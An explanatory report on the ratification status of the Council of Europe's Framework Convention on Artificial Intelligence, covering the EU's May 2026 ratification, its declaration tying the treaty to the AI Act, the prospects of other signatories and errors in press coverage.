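The EU ratified the Convention on 15 May 2026, 20 months after signing it. On 23 October 2026 it was still the only signatory to have ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, and there is no sign of another ratification since. Berset was present when the EU handed in its ratification, but the EU decided to ratify through its own procedure and had signed before he took office.

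### How the EU came to ratify

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed on 3 June 2025 that the EU join the treaty, according to its *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). The treaty had been signed in Vilnius nine months earlier. The proposal then needed the European Parliament's consent and a final decision by the Council of the European Union. Parliament can accept or reject a treaty but cannot amend it. The Council of the European Union consists of ministers from the 27 EU governments and is separate from the Council of Europe.

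Two parliamentary committees backed the treaty in January 2026 by 77 votes to 19, with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The ministers adopted the final decision on 21 April.

José Cepeda of Spain and Paulo Cunha of Portugal, who steered the treaty through Parliament, set out their reasons in the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026). They expected the Convention to change little inside the EU because they saw it as an international baseline and thought EU law already gave people more protection in more detail. They noted, for example, that the AI Act explicitly requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them in use, whereas the Convention does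 not. They saw the benefit mainly abroad, where the treaty would give the EU's approach a recognised legal footing and other signatories might spread it.

This helps to explain why the EU ratified first. It had adopted the AI Act before it signed the Convention, so it did not have to write a new law to comply. Most of the other signatories have no comparable law, and for them the slow part is preparing legislation before parliament votes.

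### What the EU promised about companies

When the EU ratified the Convention, it deposited a declaration that it will implement the AI Act to apply the Convention's principles and obligations to private companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) contains the full text. The declaration would cover an American firm that sells recruitment software in Spain, but probably not a French firm that sells the same software only in Brazil.

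Norway made the same choice in a single sentence, without naming any law. The EU's version is more informative, because anyone can read the AI Act and see what companies must do. But it ties the promise to a law that the EU wrote for a different purpose. The AI Act places its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, while the Convention's principles cover any AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If a harmful system falls outside the list, the EU will have to rely on its other laws, including those on data protection and discrimination. The declaration says only that such laws "may also apply".

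Cepeda and Cunha described the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment as an important link to the Convention. But the act requires the assessment only from certain users of high-risk systems, mainly public authorities and firms that provide public services. The Convention's duty to manage risks is not limited to those users.

The declaration could matter more if the race to the bottom that Berset feared in Davos led the EU to weaken the AI Act. Once the Convention is in force, the EU could still amend the act, but its laws as a whole would have to keep enough protection to meet its treaty duties. Those duties are general, so they would prevent only fairly drastic cuts to protection.

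In their April decision, the EU's governments told the Commission not to discuss AI activities related to national security, or take a position on them, at meetings of the Conference of the Parties. EU law leaves national security to each country. The EU, the treaty's largest party, will therefore not help to clarify one of the treaty's most disputed exemptions.

### Berset in Chișinău

The EU ratified the treaty during a meeting of the Council of Europe's foreign ministers in Chișinău, Moldova. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification in one sentence, noting that the Secretary General was present but not quoting him. The organisation does not seem to have published any remarks he may have made as he accepted the document.

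Berset did not mention the AI treaty in his opening speech that morning, the full text of which is in the Council of Europe's *Draft Minutes* (2026). He spoke about support for Ukraine, migration and foreign interference, which he said was reaching into elections, courts, schools and phones "one algorithm at a time". When he told the ministers that "a Framework Convention is the right legal instrument", he was asking for a new treaty on foreign information manipulation. The ministers instructed him to submit proposals for one, according to the Council of Europe's *Foreign ministers establish Special Tribunal for Ukraine, make declaration on migration*.

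Vesna Kos, the EU's ambassador to the Council of Europe, announced the ratification herself near the end of her speech, after Ukraine and migration.

This looks like a missed opportunity, because the foreign ministers of Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom led their delegations, and all four countries had signed the Convention without ratifying it. Berset could have told them that one ratification had just arrived and that four were still missing. But the ministers had come mainly to set up a special tribunal for Russia's aggression against Ukraine, and a Russian strike had killed 24 people in Kyiv the day before. Berset may have judged that the AI treaty could wait, or he may have raised it in private.

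Berset had been clearer in Skopje a week earlier, when North Macedonia signed the treaty. MIA quoted him as saying that "the next priority is ratification and implementation". He gave no date, but this was the closest he came to asking North Macedonia to ratify.

### Who can supply the other four

At least three of the four missing ratifications must come from member states, and the fourth could come from any signatory.

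Under the April decision, no EU country can join on its own for now. The Council of the European Union relied on the EU's founding treaties, under which only the EU may conclude an international agreement that may affect common EU rules or alter their scope. The Convention covers largely the same subjects as the AI Act, so the Council concluded that "only the Union should become a party". The Council had used the same reasoning before the EU signed, in its *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024).

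The treaty will bind the EU's 27 member states, because EU law commits them to agreements that the EU concludes. But members such as France and Germany cannot add to the number of ratifications.

Both decisions contain one exception, which concerns voting in the conference of the parties. The EU wants 27 votes there, one for each of its countries. If it cannot get them, the Commission should propose letting the 27 countries join the Convention alongside the EU. This exception cannot help bring the Convention into force, because the parties will negotiate votes only afterwards, when they have a year to agree on the conference's rules of procedure by consensus.

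The dispute over votes gives other governments a reason to hurry. If the EU and four states were the first parties, the EU would hold 27 of 31 votes under its own proposal. Since the rules require consensus, any of the four could reject that proposal. A state that ratified later would have to accept whatever the first parties had agreed. Berset did not use this argument in New York or Davos, though it might persuade a foreign ministry more easily than a general appeal to shared values.

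At least three ratifications must therefore come from the 19 member states outside the EU, 15 of which have signed. Monaco is one of the four that would have to sign before ratifying. It chaired the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers from May to November 2026, but its foreign minister did not mention the AI treaty when she presented its priorities in Chișinău.

Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway may be the most promising group. They belong to the European Economic Area, through which they adopt most of the EU's single-market law, and the EU intended the AI Act to extend to them. Once they apply it, they could ratify the Convention on much the same basis as the EU did. That would meet the requirement for three member states and leave one more ratification needed, which would not have to come from a member state.

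### Where ratification stands

Among the states considered here, only Switzerland has a published timetable. On 12 February 2025, six weeks before signing, the Swiss government confirmed that it intended to ratify and to change national law accordingly. The justice department is leading the drafting of these changes, with other departments, and the government expected to open a public consultation on them by the end of 2026.

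Even if it meets that date, Swiss ratification before 2028 looks unlikely. A Swiss consultation normally lasts at least three months. The government must then revise the draft and send it to parliament, where both chambers must approve it. Citizens can usually demand a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days.

In July 2026, Albert Rösti called for "minimal" international governance of AI, SWI swissinfo.ch reported. His call suggests that Switzerland will not rush to ratify the treaty or go far beyond what it requires, though it is not a refusal to ratify. In Chișinău, Switzerland's foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, called for more targeted international cooperation with visible results and did not mention the AI treaty either.

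The United Kingdom, Norway, Ukraine and the United States do not appear to have publicly explained why they have not yet ratified the treaty, so any account of their reasons is partly guesswork.

Once a British government decides to ratify a treaty, the procedure is fairly quick. The government lays the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days and can ratify it unless either chamber objects. But British governments normally bring domestic law into line first, and that step is the most likely to cause a delay. Norway already made the main political choice in its declaration on companies, and may be waiting for its national version of the AI Act.

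On the day the EU ratified the AI Convention, four other signatories ratified different treaties. Ukraine, though at war, ratified the treaty on compensation for war damage, which governments had adopted within the previous six months. Moldova ratified a data protection treaty, Liechtenstein one on terrorism, and Armenia one on the manipulation of sports competitions. These governments can complete a ratification, some of them quickly, though for Ukraine compensation from Russia is plainly more urgent than rules on AI.

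The United States is the least likely of the four to ratify and also the least necessary. If a president submits the Convention to the Senate as a treaty, two thirds of the senators present must approve it, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in rules like the Convention's. An American ratification could fill only the fourth place, which Canada, Israel, Japan, Uruguay or another member state could fill equally well. It would still matter a great deal for the treaty's influence, since many of the leading AI companies are American.

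### How the pace compares

The Convention is slower than some earlier Council of Europe treaties, but not unusually slow. The Cybercrime Convention took 31 months to enter into force under the same rule. The treaty against human trafficking had a stricter requirement of ten ratifications, eight of them from member states. It opened in May 2005 and entered into force in February 2008, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications of Treaty 197* (2017). Those 32 months included the same three-month wait at the end, so the tenth ratification must have arrived in October 2007, about 29 months after the opening.

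The AI Convention will reach the same age in February 2027. It needs half as many ratifications but had received only one after almost 26 months.

The time other treaties have taken to enter into force varies widely. An additional protocol on preventing terrorism took 20 months, according to a list on the Council of Europe's website, while a protocol that lets national supreme courts ask the European Court of Human Rights for advice took almost five years. The AI Convention would therefore not be unusual even if it entered into force in 2029.

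The comparison with the trafficking treaty is also a little unfair. All 46 Council of Europe member states, including EU countries, could ratify that treaty and count towards its total. The EU joined the AI Convention as a single party in place of its 27 members. This gave the treaty its first ratification, but left only 19 states that could provide the three member-state ratifications it needs.

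The foreign ministers plan to meet next on 12 May 2027 in Montenegro, which has signed the Convention. Governments often use such meetings to hand in ratifications. If they handed in all four missing ratifications that day, the Convention would enter into force on 1 September 2027, just under three years after it opened for signature.

### Mistaken claims about the treaty's status

Some websites report that the treaty is already in force. An August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024), an article on the website of the auditing firm BABL AI, gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and lists the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova among the states that had ratified. None of the four had ratified the treaty, and France had not even signed it, which it could not do alone. The original article, below the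 update, explains the rule for entry into force correctly.

Reports on the EU's ratification have caused a different confusion. According to CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention*, the EU is now formally a party "alongside individual member states". But no state had ratified by then, and the EU will become a party only when the Convention enters into force. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the treaty as open to EU member states, although the EU's own decisions bar them from joining for now. It also presents the March 2026 vote as consent to the EU's signature, but the EU had signed 18 months earlier and the vote concerned ratification.

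MIA reported Berset as saying that North Macedonia was the 46th country to join, but it was the 20th signatory, counting the EU. The Council of Europe has 46 members, which may explain the mistake.

The Council of Europe states in its leaflet that "all G7 members" have signed. This is defensible as a description of where the rules will apply, since the treaty will bind France, Germany and Italy through the EU. But it makes the treaty look closer to entry into force than it is, because those three governments cannot add ratifications of their own.
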